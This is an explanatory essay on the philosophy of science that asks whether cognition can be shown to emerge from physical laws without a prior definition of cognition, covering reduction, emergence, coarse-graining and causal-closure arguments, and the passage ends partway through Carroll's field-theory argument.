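# Can we show that cognition emerges from physical laws before we know what cognition is?

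## What the question asks

Cognition is a general term for activities such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding. Many scientists and philosophers hold that it arises from ordinary matter obeying physical laws. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a typical version of this view in describing work by Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy. It says that cognition is an emergent property of the brain, and that studying single cells will not reveal it, just as studying a phone's pixels under a microscope will not reveal what the video shows.

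Cognitive science has no agreed account of what cognition is. *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* (Akagi, 2017) describes a field whose members broadly agree on their topics (perception, learning, memory, language, motor control) but not on what makes them all cases of one thing. In *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), eleven researchers writing separately for *Current Biology* gave answers that differ even on whether the term is worth keeping.

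People assert with some confidence that cognition comes from physics, but they cannot say what cognition is. Whether that is a mistake depends on what they mean by "emerges from physical laws" and on how much one must understand about cognition to "know what cognition is." Both phrases have several meanings.

### Levels, supervenience and reduction

Microphysics is the theory of the smallest known constituents of matter and the laws they obey. We rarely need to describe everyday things in those terms. The air in a bicycle tyre has a pressure that a gauge can measure, and it also consists of roughly 10²³ molecules, each with its own position and speed. We can therefore describe the same air at two levels. An enormous number of molecular arrangements have the same pressure. When we describe the air by its pressure, we group those arrangements together and ignore their differences, which physicists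 call coarse-graining. The higher level can be useful on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes that we can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

Supervenience is the weakest relation between levels that matters here. A higher level supervenes on a lower one when the higher level cannot differ unless the lower one does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same colours in the same places, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. The painting's price and the identity of its painter do not, because they depend on history. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some mental phenomena may depend on a person's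 surroundings as well as on the brain, much as the price depends on more than the canvas. The safest version of the thesis therefore uses the physical facts about the whole world as its base, not only those inside the skull.

The mental supervenes on the physical if two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically. This "cannot" may mean that the laws of nature rule out such a difference, or that no possible laws would allow it. Almost everyone accepts supervenience in the first, weaker sense, even dualists who take the mind to be a separate substance, so agreement on supervenience settles less than it seems to.

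Reduction, in the sense of showing that a higher-level theory follows from a lower-level one, demands more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* traces the recent debate to Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science. In Nagel's model the laws of the higher-level theory are logical consequences of the lower-level theory, together with statements that link the two vocabularies. The gas laws show how this works. Take a box of volume *V* that contains *N* molecules of mass *m*. Each molecule pushes on a wall when it bounces off, and if one adds up the pushes, Newton's laws give

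*pV* = ⅓ *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩,

where *p* is the pressure and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. Temperature has not appeared yet. The familiar law *pV* = *NkT*, with *T* for temperature and *k* for a constant of nature, follows only once somebody adds that the average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩, equals (3/2)*kT*. Philosophers call such an addition a bridge principle. Nagel allowed that it might express what a word means, or a convention, or an empirical discovery. (Molecules are themselves well above microphysics. Most worked examples of reduction join neighbouring levels and do not run all the way down.)

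### Weak and strong emergence

"Emergence" has the least settled meaning of these terms. It generally means that something depends on a lower level but is also partly independent of it, and authors define both the dependence and the independence differently. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that exactly two forms can account for the usual examples, a weak form that is compatible with the view that everything is physical and a strong form that is not. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, draws a similar distinction based on what one can deduce.

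Weak emergence is higher-level behaviour that is new or surprising but follows in principle from the lower level. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, which is surprising but follows from how drivers brake and pull away. Chalmers uses the more exact example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Few people who read that rule would expect "gliders", small groups of live cells that move diagonally across the grid, but every step a glider takes follows from the rule and the starting pattern.

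In strong emergence, higher-level properties or laws do not follow from the lower level, even in principle. An undisputed everyday example is hard to find, but the abandoned belief in vital forces illustrates the idea. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) remarks that it was sensible to believe living things depended on such forces before biochemistry and molecular biology matured, roughly between 1860 and 1960. If vital forces had existed, complete knowledge of a seed's chemistry would not have been enough to deduce that it would grow. They would also have violated the completeness of physics, the thesis that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

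Weakly emergent cognition would be one more example of how much simple laws can produce, whereas strongly emergent cognition would mean that our list of fundamental laws is incomplete. Chalmers noticed that the papers for a 2002 workshop in Granada divided about evenly between these two uses of "emergence", so the participants were in obvious danger of talking past each other. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, uses the word in a third sense, independent of this distinction, for behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of a system's parts. He argues that one can often deduce such behaviour from a theory of the parts, so cognition could be emergent in this sense and still be reducible.

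### Three claims in one sentence

"Cognition emerges from physical laws" can express at least three claims. The dependence claim is that the physical facts determine the facts about cognition, whether or not anyone can trace how. The derivation claim is that one can deduce facts about cognition from physical facts and laws. The explanation claim is that physical facts make it possible to understand why cognition occurs and takes the form it does.

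The derivation claim concerns what follows logically from the laws and conditions. Nobody expects to carry out the deduction for a whole brain in practice. Chalmers imagines a "Laplacean superbeing" that knows every physical fact and has unlimited powers of calculation.

The forged El Greco shows how the dependence claim can hold without the other two. If the original is well composed, so is the copy, since nothing on the canvas differs. Butterfield treats the supervenience of such aesthetic properties as a standard and largely uncontentious example, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about beauty. Someone with a full list of the pigment molecules and their positions, along with the laws of optics, could calculate what light each patch of canvas will reflect. She could not yet deduce that the picture is well composed, because neither the list nor the laws contain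 that term or anything that would introduce it. Nor would she know why this arrangement succeeds and a slightly different one would fail. Anybody who has the concept of good composition may be able to picture the canvas from the list and judge it, but then her grasp of the concept supplies something that the list left out.

Scientists can also discover a dependence before they can explain it. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz reported that metals which conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, and that the ratio between the two conductivities is nearly the same for different metals at a given temperature. The explanation, that electrons carry both the heat and the charge, came only after the discovery of the electron some forty years later. Stating that two things vary together does not explain why they do. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive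 Science quotes, wrote of supervenience, "What is interesting is the reason why it holds." Wiedemann and Franz could measure both of their quantities, though, which matters for the comparison with cognition.

It is less clear whether a successful derivation also explains what it derives. Nagel considered reduction a kind of explanation and wanted the linking statements to use terms with a real role in the lower-level theory. Some philosophers think that if the physical equivalent of "remembering" were an immense list of alternative arrangements of particles, a deduction through that list would explain nothing. Butterfield, following Elliott Sober, sees no reason why such a deduction should fail to explain the law it derives. Someone who accepts the derivation claim may therefore still have to argue for the explanation claim.

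### What knowing what cognition is might mean

The other half of the question is also ambiguous, as an everyday example shows. Most people can recognise a lock, and with a little thought they can describe what it does: it keeps something shut against anyone who lacks the key or the code. This description doesn't specify a material or mechanism, so padlocks and combination locks both satisfy it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and the lock is one of Butterfield's examples of it. A definition without counterexamples is harder to produce. It would have to correctly classify childproof caps, doors that have rusted shut and locks so badly made that any key opens them.

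We can recognise clear cases of cognition without any theory. Recalling a telephone number is one, and digesting lunch is not. Describing what cognition does takes more. Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook *Cognitive Psychology* described it as the processes that transform, store, recover and use what comes in through the senses. In Bayne and colleagues, the neuroscientist Michael Shadlen emphasises flexibility, contingency and freedom from immediacy, meaning that the processes are not controlled by each momentary change in the environment. He adds that being able to recognise these features matters more to neuroscience than having a precise definition. A definition without counterexamples would also have to give the right answer for a rook that drops stones into a tube to raise the water level, and for plants and bacteria.

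In this report, the target is the higher-level phenomenon whose relation to physics is in question, and a characterisation is any statement of what the target is that lets someone judge whether it is present. A definition is the strictest kind of characterisation. Neisser's description counts as one if it is good enough to tell cases of cognition from other cases. Merely recognising the target does not count, because it produces no statement.

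Someone might think that recognising clear cases of remembering is enough to establish that memory depends on the brain, because doctors can observe which injuries destroy it. The same person might also think that nobody could derive memory from physics without a description of what memory does. Another person might insist on a definition for both purposes, because evidence about memory is evidence about cognition only if memory belongs together with the other things we call cognition. The two would answer the title question differently, and might not notice that they had different claims, or different standards of knowledge, in mind.

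### Cognition and conscious experience

Conscious experience is what it feels like to see red or to be in pain. Cognition need not involve it. The psychologist Richard Byrne, in Bayne and colleagues, uses "cognition" to mean acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information, whether or not any of this is conscious. The difference matters because some of the best-known arguments against deriving the mind from physics concern experience alone. Chalmers considers consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence, partly because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not, it seems, deduce what seeing red is like. She might still be able to deduce that people will sort ripe tomatoes from green ones and remember where they put them. A complete physical account of memory could likewise leave the feeling of remembering unexplained. However, some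 researchers reserve "cognition" for reasoning of a kind that is typically available to awareness, and on their usage an argument about experience may also bear on cognition.

### Four positions

On one view, researchers must characterise cognition before anyone can show that it emerges from physical laws. On another, general arguments from physics can settle whether it does, whatever cognition turns out to be. Others hold that researchers can define and explain cognition together, starting with a rough idea of it and revising that idea in light of their results. A fourth view, which the British emergentists of the early twentieth century made famous, is that mind follows its own laws, which nobody could deduce from the laws of physics.

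## The view that cognition must be characterised first

People who want cognition characterised first argue that we cannot show that something follows from physics without saying what it is. Until then, a deduction has no conclusion to reach, and "cognition emerges from physical laws" is not yet a claim that anyone could prove or refute. The argument is strong because philosophers and physicists who tried to define emergence and reduction exactly kept finding that whether something counted as emergent or reducible depended on choices that the laws of physics do not settle.

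### Emergent relative to what

People used to call the transparency of water emergent because they thought nobody could have predicted it from hydrogen and oxygen. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that such claims are incomplete, crediting part of the argument to Kurt Grelling.

The claims don't specify what counts as a part. Anyone who knows the volume of each brick in a wall can add them up to get the volume of the wall (ignoring the mortar). Someone who knows only the volume of each molecule can't, because there is space between molecules. So whether the wall's volume is emergent depends on whether we count bricks or molecules as its parts. Hempel and Oppenheim write *Pt* for the chosen part relation, which might be "brick of", "molecule in" or "cell of".

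One also has to say which properties of the parts a prediction may use. If it may use all of them, nothing is emergent. For example, hydrogen has the property of forming a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen in the right way, and the transparency of water follows from that property. The prediction must therefore use only a restricted class of attributes, *G*, that excludes properties that already specify the result being predicted. With this restriction, even simple things can be emergent. Two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts in series and 1.5 volts in parallel, so the voltages of the individual batteries do not determine the voltage of the pair. If *G* also includes the wiring, the voltage of the pair is no longer emergent.

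The last missing item is the theory, *T*. Sarcolactic acid, a substance found in muscle, rotates the plane of polarised light. Chemists can predict this from the fact that one carbon atom in the molecule holds four different atoms or groups, but only if their theory includes the law that such molecules rotate light. The rotation is therefore emergent only relative to a theory that lacks this law. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects how much we know at a given time and is not a trait of the phenomenon itself. They also cited Mendeleev's 1871 description of germanium, which was not discovered until 1886, against the view that some properties cannot be predicted before anyone has observed them.

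On their definition, a characteristic *W* of an object is emergent relative to *T*, *Pt* and *G* if nobody could use *T* and a description of the object's *Pt*-parts in terms of the attributes in *G* to deduce that the object has *W*.

On this account, mental phenomena are emergent, but for a reason that Hempel and Oppenheim call trivial. The vocabulary of physics and chemistry does not include "remember" or "decide", and we cannot deduce a substantive statement about remembering from premises that have nothing to do with remembering. Traffic jams are emergent for the same reason, since the term appears in no law of physics. To make the claim non-trivial, Hempel and Oppenheim add to *T* all the known laws that connect the physical terms with the psychological ones. The emergence of mind then means that, at present, theories of microscopic structure do not explain large classes of psychological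 phenomena, which could cease to be true as science advances.

Of the definition's four blanks, *W* is easy to overlook because the examples fill it so easily. People know how to measure a volume, a voltage or the rotation of a beam of light, but nobody has a comparable procedure for cognition. This also makes it harder to choose *T*. Suppose a neuroscientist adds the law that any creature with a certain pattern of neural activity has cognition. The deduction now works, much as it did when making transparent liquids counted as a property of hydrogen. The new law might be a great discovery, or it might only assume the conclusion. To tell which, we need a way to judge whether cognition is present that does not rely on the law.

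### Connecting the two vocabularies

For every term that the lower-level theory lacks, Ernest Nagel required a bridge principle connecting it to that theory. Philosophers call this requirement the condition of connectability. For gases, the principle linking temperature to the kinetic energy of the molecules meets this condition.

Before anyone proposed that link, physicists could already measure temperature by the expansion of mercury in a tube, and they had a law relating it to pressure and volume. Nagel wanted the terms of both sciences to have meanings that explicit rules or established procedures make clear, but he admitted that few working sciences live up to this. The demand for a characterisation is therefore not a demand for a perfect definition, though critics sometimes take it to be one. For the gas laws, it was enough that physicists could measure temperature with a thermometer.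 Some parts of cognition can be measured in a similar way. A psychologist can count how many digits a person is able to repeat back, for instance, but that measures only one kind of memory, and a person who does badly at it may reason very well.

Some of Nagel's critics have argued that he got the order of events wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, New Wave reductionists hold that scientists first compare two theories, notice that parts of them have the same structure, and only then infer the bridge principles that link them. The gas laws can be read this way. Comparing the equation from mechanics with the one from experiment shows what temperature would have to be for the two to agree.

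If the critics are right about this, "first" is too strong, because the link between the vocabularies may be established at the same time as the reduction. But the comparison still needs two things, and one of them was a law about temperature that physicists had already stated. Nagel's condition therefore supports only the claim that a characterisation can come no later than the derivation that uses it. This claim is weaker than the view's name suggests, but it still rules out a finished derivation of cognition by people who cannot yet say what cognition is.

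### Kim's three steps

Jaegwon Kim thought that Nagel had asked for too little. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim 1999) objects that a Nagelian reduction takes laws of the form "whenever this neural condition occurs, the person is in pain" as premises and leaves them unexplained. These laws are exactly what believers in emergence wanted somebody to explain, including why the condition comes with pain rather than an itch. A Nagelian reduction is even compatible with dualism. If God had set mind and body running in step, like two clocks, reliable laws would connect them, and one could use those laws to derive psychology from physics even though the mind was still a separate thing.

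Kim proposes three steps instead and illustrates them with the gene:

1. State the target's causal role. A gene is whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring.
2. Find what fills the role. In living things on Earth it is DNA.
3. Explain how it does so. Molecular biology describes how DNA codes and passes on the information.

To have a higher-level property *E* is to have some lower-level property *P* that certain conditions cause and that in turn causes certain effects. The reduction then needs no bridge law. If being a gene is being whatever plays a certain causal role, and DNA plays that role, nobody has to explain why genes accompany DNA. This depends on first defining the higher-level property by its causal role, a step Kim calls functionalisation and considers necessary for any reduction.

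Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, works through a cognitive example, the ability to think about what other people are thinking. Some psychologists attribute this ability to a dedicated mechanism. For the first step, they describe the mechanism as taking input from systems that follow another person's gaze, share attention and support empathy, and sending its judgements to the systems for language and behaviour. For the second, evidence links the ability to activity in the right temporal parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain's right side. For the third, Endicott describes how neurons pass on signals. Transmitter molecules bind to receptors, sodium ions rush into the cell, and the change runs along the cell until it releases transmitter molecules of its own. Without this step, he argues, it would be a brute fact that this region fills this role,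 and no physicalist should accept that.

The third step looks incomplete here. Neurons transmit signals in this way all over the brain, including in regions that have nothing to do with other people's thoughts. Endicott's chemistry explains how the region fills its role if that role is only to receive signals from some systems and send them to others, but it explains very little if the role includes getting other people's beliefs roughly right. How much there is to explain depends on how much we include in the role at the start, and this is a better argument for characterising cognition early than any general remark about definitions.

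Kim himself was optimistic about cognition. He thought people could design systems that perceive, reason and use information to guide what they do, and that arguably they already had. His doubts about the first step concerned conscious experience. He also did not think of that step as something to finish in an armchair. People decide how much of a property's causal behaviour to build into its definition partly on the basis of what they have found out, and Kim says the boundary between the conceptual and the empirical part is bound to be vague and to move. (David Chalmers and Frank Jackson go further and would accept an ability to recognise cases in place of any stated role.)

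Kim's method doesn't require a single role that covers all of cognition. Researchers could reduce one kind of memory, then another, then attention, and so on. This seems the most realistic way to use the method, and it makes the demand for a characterisation much easier to meet. To make a general claim about cognition, though, someone would still have to say what counts as cognition, and why a plant's response to light does or doesn't.

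### The same physics under two groupings

One can make the case almost without words like "definition" and "role". Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, treat a theory as a set of states and a rule for how the state changes. A higher-level theory has its own states and rule, and a map Φ takes lower-level states to higher-level ones, usually many to one. This is coarse-graining in the sense of the previous section.

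The map has to fit both rules. Take any lower-level state *a*. We can let it change by the lower-level rule and then look up its group, or we can look up its group and then apply the higher-level rule. Emergence requires that both routes end in the same place:

Φ(*E*ₗₒᵥᵥ(*a*)) = *E*ₕᵢgₕ(Φ(*a*)),

where the two *E*s are the rules for one step of time. Mathematicians say that such a map commutes with the dynamics.

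A system with four states illustrates this. Its physics consists entirely of going from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, forever. The states can be grouped in pairs either as odd {1,3} and even {2,4}, or as low {1,2} and high {3,4}.

| Change of state | Odd and even | Low and high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | odd → even | low → low |
| 2 → 3 | even → odd | low → high |
| 3 → 4 | odd → even | high → high |
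| 4 → 1 | even → odd | high → low |

Under the odd/even grouping, the system always alternates between odd and even, and someone could discover and use this law without knowing about the four states. The other grouping has no such law. State 1 stays in the low group and state 2 leaves it, so knowing that the system is low doesn't tell us whether it will stay low. Even though we know the system's physics completely, we can't say whether its higher-level behaviour obeys a law that follows from that physics until we specify a grouping.

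Carroll and Parola add two conditions that prevent cheating. First, the map must stay the same over time. Otherwise we could let "low" mean {1,2} now, {2,3} a moment later and {3,4} after that, and a system that began low would stay low forever, by a law we had manufactured. Second, the next higher-level state must depend only on the present one. An observer who also recorded the previous group could predict the sequence of low and high, since each group lasts two steps. But this observer could use the record to tell state 1 from state 2, and so would be tracking all four states under other names.

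Throwing away information about a system usually makes it harder to predict, and Carroll and Parola stress that we should not expect a random coarse-graining to have laws. In real systems, even the coarse-grainings that do have laws tend to work only approximately and under limited conditions. A word such as "remembering" puts an immense number of physical states into one group. If there are laws of remembering, they hold for some ways of drawing that group's boundary and fail for others, so a person who has not said which states count as remembering has not specified which grouping to test.

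The example also shows a limit of the argument. In both columns the number fixes the label, so a system in state 3 is both odd and high. Likewise, if cognition is a grouping of physical states, the physical facts fix the facts about cognition whichever grouping it is, and we can know this without characterising cognition. The demand for a characterisation is therefore a strong objection to the derivation and explanation claims, but a much weaker one to the dependence claim. Carroll and others who think physics already settles the matter make use of this weakness.

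They must assume that cognition is a grouping, and Carroll and Parola's classification shows that this is a substantive assumption. In Type 0 emergence, the lower-level theory need not specify any division into parts, as when classical mechanics arises from quantum mechanics under suitable conditions. In Type 1, particular small parts make up each large one, and the map from lower-level to higher-level states may be simple or very complicated to compute. Type 2 allows higher-level things without this local basis. In all three types, the map gives each lower-level state at most one higher-level state. In Type 3, however, the higher-level theory contains features that the lower-level one lacks altogether, and a single physical state might go with several higher-level states. If cognition were Type 3, no grouping would capture it and the dependence claim would be false. So even that claim assumes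 something about cognition, though far less than a definition would.

### Searching through the groupings

One reply to the four-state example is that nobody needs to choose a grouping, because a computer could try them all and keep the ones that have laws. Four states can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways. Three of these satisfy Carroll and Parola's condition: keeping every state separate, putting all the states together, and separating odd from even. The first two are uninformative, so the search finds the one interesting level without help. If the same method worked for a brain, physics would supply the levels, and cognition would presumably be among them.

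In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) developed the mathematics for this kind of search. They take computer programs as their model. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. They call a level informationally closed if knowing the microscopic details as well as the level's own history would not predict its future any better than knowing the history alone.

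One example from Rosas and colleagues is a gas of *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If there are *z* molecules in the left chamber, then *z* falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are where, so the count has a law of its own. Rosas and colleagues prove that finding closed levels is closely related to the older problem of finding which states of a random process one can lump together. Mathematicians already have algorithms for that problem.

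Closure alone admits too many levels. Pure noise is closed, because microscopic details don't help to predict it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts as a level. All fifteen groupings of the four-state cycle also pass the test, because it allows a level to use its whole history, and any sequence of labels that repeats forever can be predicted from its own history. Rosas and colleagues therefore construct the simplest machine that could produce each closed level's behaviour, and they treat levels with the same machine as equivalent. The grouping into low and high needs a machine with four states, which is the original system. The grouping into odd and even needs two states, and the grouping that puts everything together needs one. So the fifteen groupings reduce to three machines, which correspond to the three groupings that Carroll and Parola's condition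 allows.

This is a serious answer to the complaint that levels are arbitrary. But the number of possible groupings grows so quickly (ten states already allow 115,975) that searching a brain would require very good shortcuts. Even with them, the search would produce only a structured list of levels, and we would still need a way to tell which of them is cognition.

Rosas and colleagues give an example that shows how hard this could be. Each cell in a ring contains a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s are found among it and its two neighbours, and otherwise it becomes 0. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes. This parity is a closed level, which Rosas and colleagues classify as a non-trivial one that stores one bit of information. Most people would deny that the ring remembers how it started. To defend that answer, they would have to say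 what remembering involves besides storing information, which is the start of a characterisation.

The Hopfield network is a standard model of associative memory in which simplified neurons settle into patterns stored in their connections. Nobody doubts that this model has to do with memory, but this is because the modeller chooses the patterns beforehand and calculates the strength of each connection from them, and so supplies the label "memory".

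Defenders of the search could answer that we would recognise cognition on the list by comparison. It might be the level found in every animal we are sure can think and never in a stone. This seems quite promising as a research plan. It also concedes the main point, because we would be using clear cases to identify cognition, although it shows that we may need much less than a definition to do so.

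### Emergence needs defining too

Not everyone accepts that a level with its own laws is emergent. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues that closure only identifies accurate summaries of a system. He tests whether a higher level adds anything to the system's causal workings by checking whether causes and effects are more tightly connected there than at lower levels.

Hoel's method scores each level by adding two measures, determinism and specificity, and subtracting 1. Determinism is how certain the next state is, given the present one, and specificity is how far different states lead to different next states. Both run from 0 to 1. In one of his examples, a system has eight states, four of which behave identically. The microscopic description scores about 0.66. Merging those four states into one raises the score to 1, the maximum, and he counts the gain as causal emergence. He too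 can search small systems by brute force, scoring every consistent grouping and choosing the best.

In the four-state cycle, each state leads to exactly one next state, so determinism is 1. No two states lead to the same one, so specificity is also 1. The score is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 before any grouping, and no grouping can improve on it. The odd/even grouping satisfies Carroll and Parola's condition perfectly but has no causal emergence in Hoel's sense. Hoel makes the same point with a system of eight states that each lead back to themselves. Sorting them into two halves gives a description that is entirely consistent with the lower level but adds nothing to it.

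Carroll and Parola ask whether a higher level has a law, whereas Hoel asks whether its causal relationships are stronger than those below. He has not noticed a fact about the four states that they missed. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the idea from physics to sociology, instead tests whether the whole has a property that its individual parts lack. The four-state system, as described, has no parts to compare. McKenzie remarks that people have associated many other features with emergence, including unpredictability and irreducibility, and that no one has established whether these are necessary or sufficient for novelty of this kind.

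Whether cognition counts as emergent could depend heavily on how emergence is defined. Suppose the basic laws of physics turn out to be deterministic and different states always lead to different states, as in most of Newtonian mechanics. A complete microphysical description would then get the highest possible score on Hoel's measure, so nothing would be causally emergent, including cognition. Hoel replies that this would hold only for a causal model of the entire universe, where he thinks the notion of causation disappears anyway. He argues that a model of a brain always leaves out some of what affects it, so it contains uncertainty that a higher level can reduce. Whether or not this reply succeeds, two researchers could agree on what cognition is and on every step of a derivation from physics, and still disagree about whether cognition emerges because they define emergence differently.

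## The view that physics already settles the matter

Some people think that physics already settles where cognition comes from. They argue that the brain consists of ordinary matter and that physicists know the laws such matter obeys, so whatever thinking turns out to be, it must be something matter does under those laws. They don't need to define cognition to argue this, just as we can work out how fast a cat will fall without defining life, because the laws of falling apply to all matter. They also don't need to choose a grouping of physical states or a measure of emergence.

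The reasoning has an obvious gap, because something besides ordinary matter might affect the brain. Philosophers have tried to close the gap with an argument about causes, and the physicist Sean Carroll with an argument from quantum field theory.

### The causal argument

In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau (2005) reasons from three premises about cases such as a woman remembering a telephone number and dialing it.

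The first is that cognition has physical effects. Here, remembering the number makes her fingers move.

The second is the completeness of physics. In Papineau's version, every physical effect that has an immediate sufficient cause has an immediate sufficient physical cause. Her fingers move because muscle fibres contract. The fibres contract because of electrochemical activity in the nerves, which results from activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The chain of physical causes continues back from there.

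The third is that physical effects do not regularly have two separate causes, each enough on its own. If remembering the number caused the movement, and physical events in her brain were already enough to cause it, then remembering the number cannot be separate from those events.

In the second premise, "sufficient" excludes physical causes that work only in combination with a non-physical one. "Immediate" excludes a chain that runs from the brain to a non-physical mind and back. The last clause allows for quantum mechanics, in which some events have no sufficient cause and physical causes fix only their probabilities. Under this premise, a non-physical mind still could not act by influencing these random events, because that would change the probabilities that physical causes have already fixed.

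The third premise is that people's actions do not always have two separate sufficient causes. A man could be shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, with either enough to kill him, but that would be a rare coincidence. If minds were separate from brains and both were sufficient causes of what people do, such a coincidence would happen every time anyone acted. Something would have to coordinate the two causes, and Papineau knows of no plausible mechanism.

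Papineau allows that different physical states might realise remembering, as different mechanisms realise a lock, so the argument need not conclude that remembering is identical with one kind of brain state. Realisation avoids competing causes, just as a lock and the bolt inside it do not compete to keep a door shut. But this requires the stronger kind of supervenience, which does not depend on the laws of nature. If only a law of nature connected remembering to the brain, they would be two things, and the finger's movement would again have two competing causes. The causal argument therefore aims to establish more than the supervenience that many dualists already accept.

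A philosopher can also avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. Papineau notes that Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have both argued for treating conscious states as by-products of the brain that have no physical effects. This is much harder to believe about cognition, because it would mean that remembering the number played no part in dialling it.

### The evidence that physics is complete

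Whether physics is complete is an empirical question, and the answer that physics supports has changed over time. Descartes thought that nature conserves the total of each body's mass multiplied by its speed, regardless of direction. A mind could then steer particles in the brain without changing that total, as long as their speeds stayed the same. Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of kinetic energy and of momentum, which depends on direction. His laws left no way for a mind to affect the brain. Since he was sure that minds and brains were different things, he concluded that minds do not affect bodies and that God had arranged for the two to run in parallel.

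Newton's physics reopened the question because it allowed forces that act without contact and set no limit on how many kinds there were. His followers recognised magnetic and chemical forces, and also vital and mental ones.

In the nineteenth century, the conservation of energy restricted what vital forces could be like. A stone thrown upwards loses kinetic energy and gains an equal amount of potential energy, which turns back into kinetic energy as it falls. Hermann von Helmholtz thought that a vital force would break this rule. If it could suspend a body's weight for a moment, someone could lift the body without doing work and then get useful work out of its fall, which would make perpetual motion possible. In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen gives this as an early example of using conservation laws to argue for the completeness of physics.

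Papineau thinks that argument is insufficient. A mental force could speed up an ion in a nerve cell by drawing on a store of mental energy, as long as the store later regained whatever energy the ion lost. Conservation requires only that the total amount of energy stay constant, whatever kinds of energy make it up.

He therefore relies on two further arguments from his 2001 article "The Rise of Physicalism", which Gibb sets out in *Physical Determinability*. The first is that forces that once looked special have repeatedly turned out to be combinations of a few basic ones, so any that remain will probably turn out to be combinations too. The second is that mental or vital forces, if they existed, should show up somewhere in living tissue. Physiologists have studied nerves and muscles closely since the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth biochemists learned a great deal about what happens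 inside cells. None of them found anything that seemed to need more than ordinary physics and chemistry. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), a summary of his article, reports his view that this evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century, which was also when most philosophers came to think of the mind as physical.

A failed search is stronger evidence the more thorough it was. Nobody has traced all the physical causes of even one human decision, so the argument generalizes from the processes physiologists have examined to those they have not. A very weak force, or one that acts only in large networks of cells, might not show up in a study of a single neuron. Some philosophers of science are less convinced than Papineau. Hendry (1999), in *Molecular Models and the Question of Physicalism*, complains that detailed empirical arguments for the completeness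 of physics are rare, and argues that the models chemists use for molecules do not support completeness.

### Carroll's argument from known physics

Carroll starts from particles instead of tissue. In quantum field theory, particles such as electrons are excitations of fields that fill space. An effective field theory is one that physicists expect to be accurate up to a stated energy, called the cutoff, whatever happens at higher energies. The Core Theory is an effective field theory that combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. It applies where gravity is weak, which is nearly everywhere except around black holes and in the very early universe.

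The argument of Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, has six steps:

1. We have good reason to think that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it agrees with all the experimental data in the everyday range.
3. There are only two ways to modify it within this framework: the known fields could behave differently, or there could be additional fields.
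4. Any change in the known fields that was large enough to matter would grossly violate what the framework leads physicists to expect, and experiments also constrain such changes.
5. Experiments show that any additional fields are too massive, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. We therefore have good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

Carroll's first step relies on what the physicist Steven Weinberg called a folk theorem. If a theory obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, keeps distant events independent of each other and describes particles at low energies, it should look like a quantum field theory at those energies. Nobody has proved this rigorously.

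The second step depends on how energetic everyday events are. Experiments have tested the Core Theory in particle collisions with energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electron volts, and pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6. Even in a speeding bullet, each proton has only about 0.01 electron volts of kinetic energy, because the bullet's energy is spread over so many particles. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, estimates that the electrochemical reactions in living things stay below 10² electron volts. Brains could therefore lie outside the theory's range only if physicists had overestimated that range by a factor of a billion.

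The same numbers help with the fourth step. An effective field theory contains an endless series of small corrections, most of which physicists leave out. The omitted terms are divided by powers of the cutoff, Λ. In a process with energy *E*, a correction divided by Λ² has a relative size of roughly

(*E*/Λ)² = (10²/10¹¹)² = 10⁻¹⁸.

This assumes that the number multiplying the correction is not enormous. Carroll says such numbers are moderate in the cases where physicists can calculate them.

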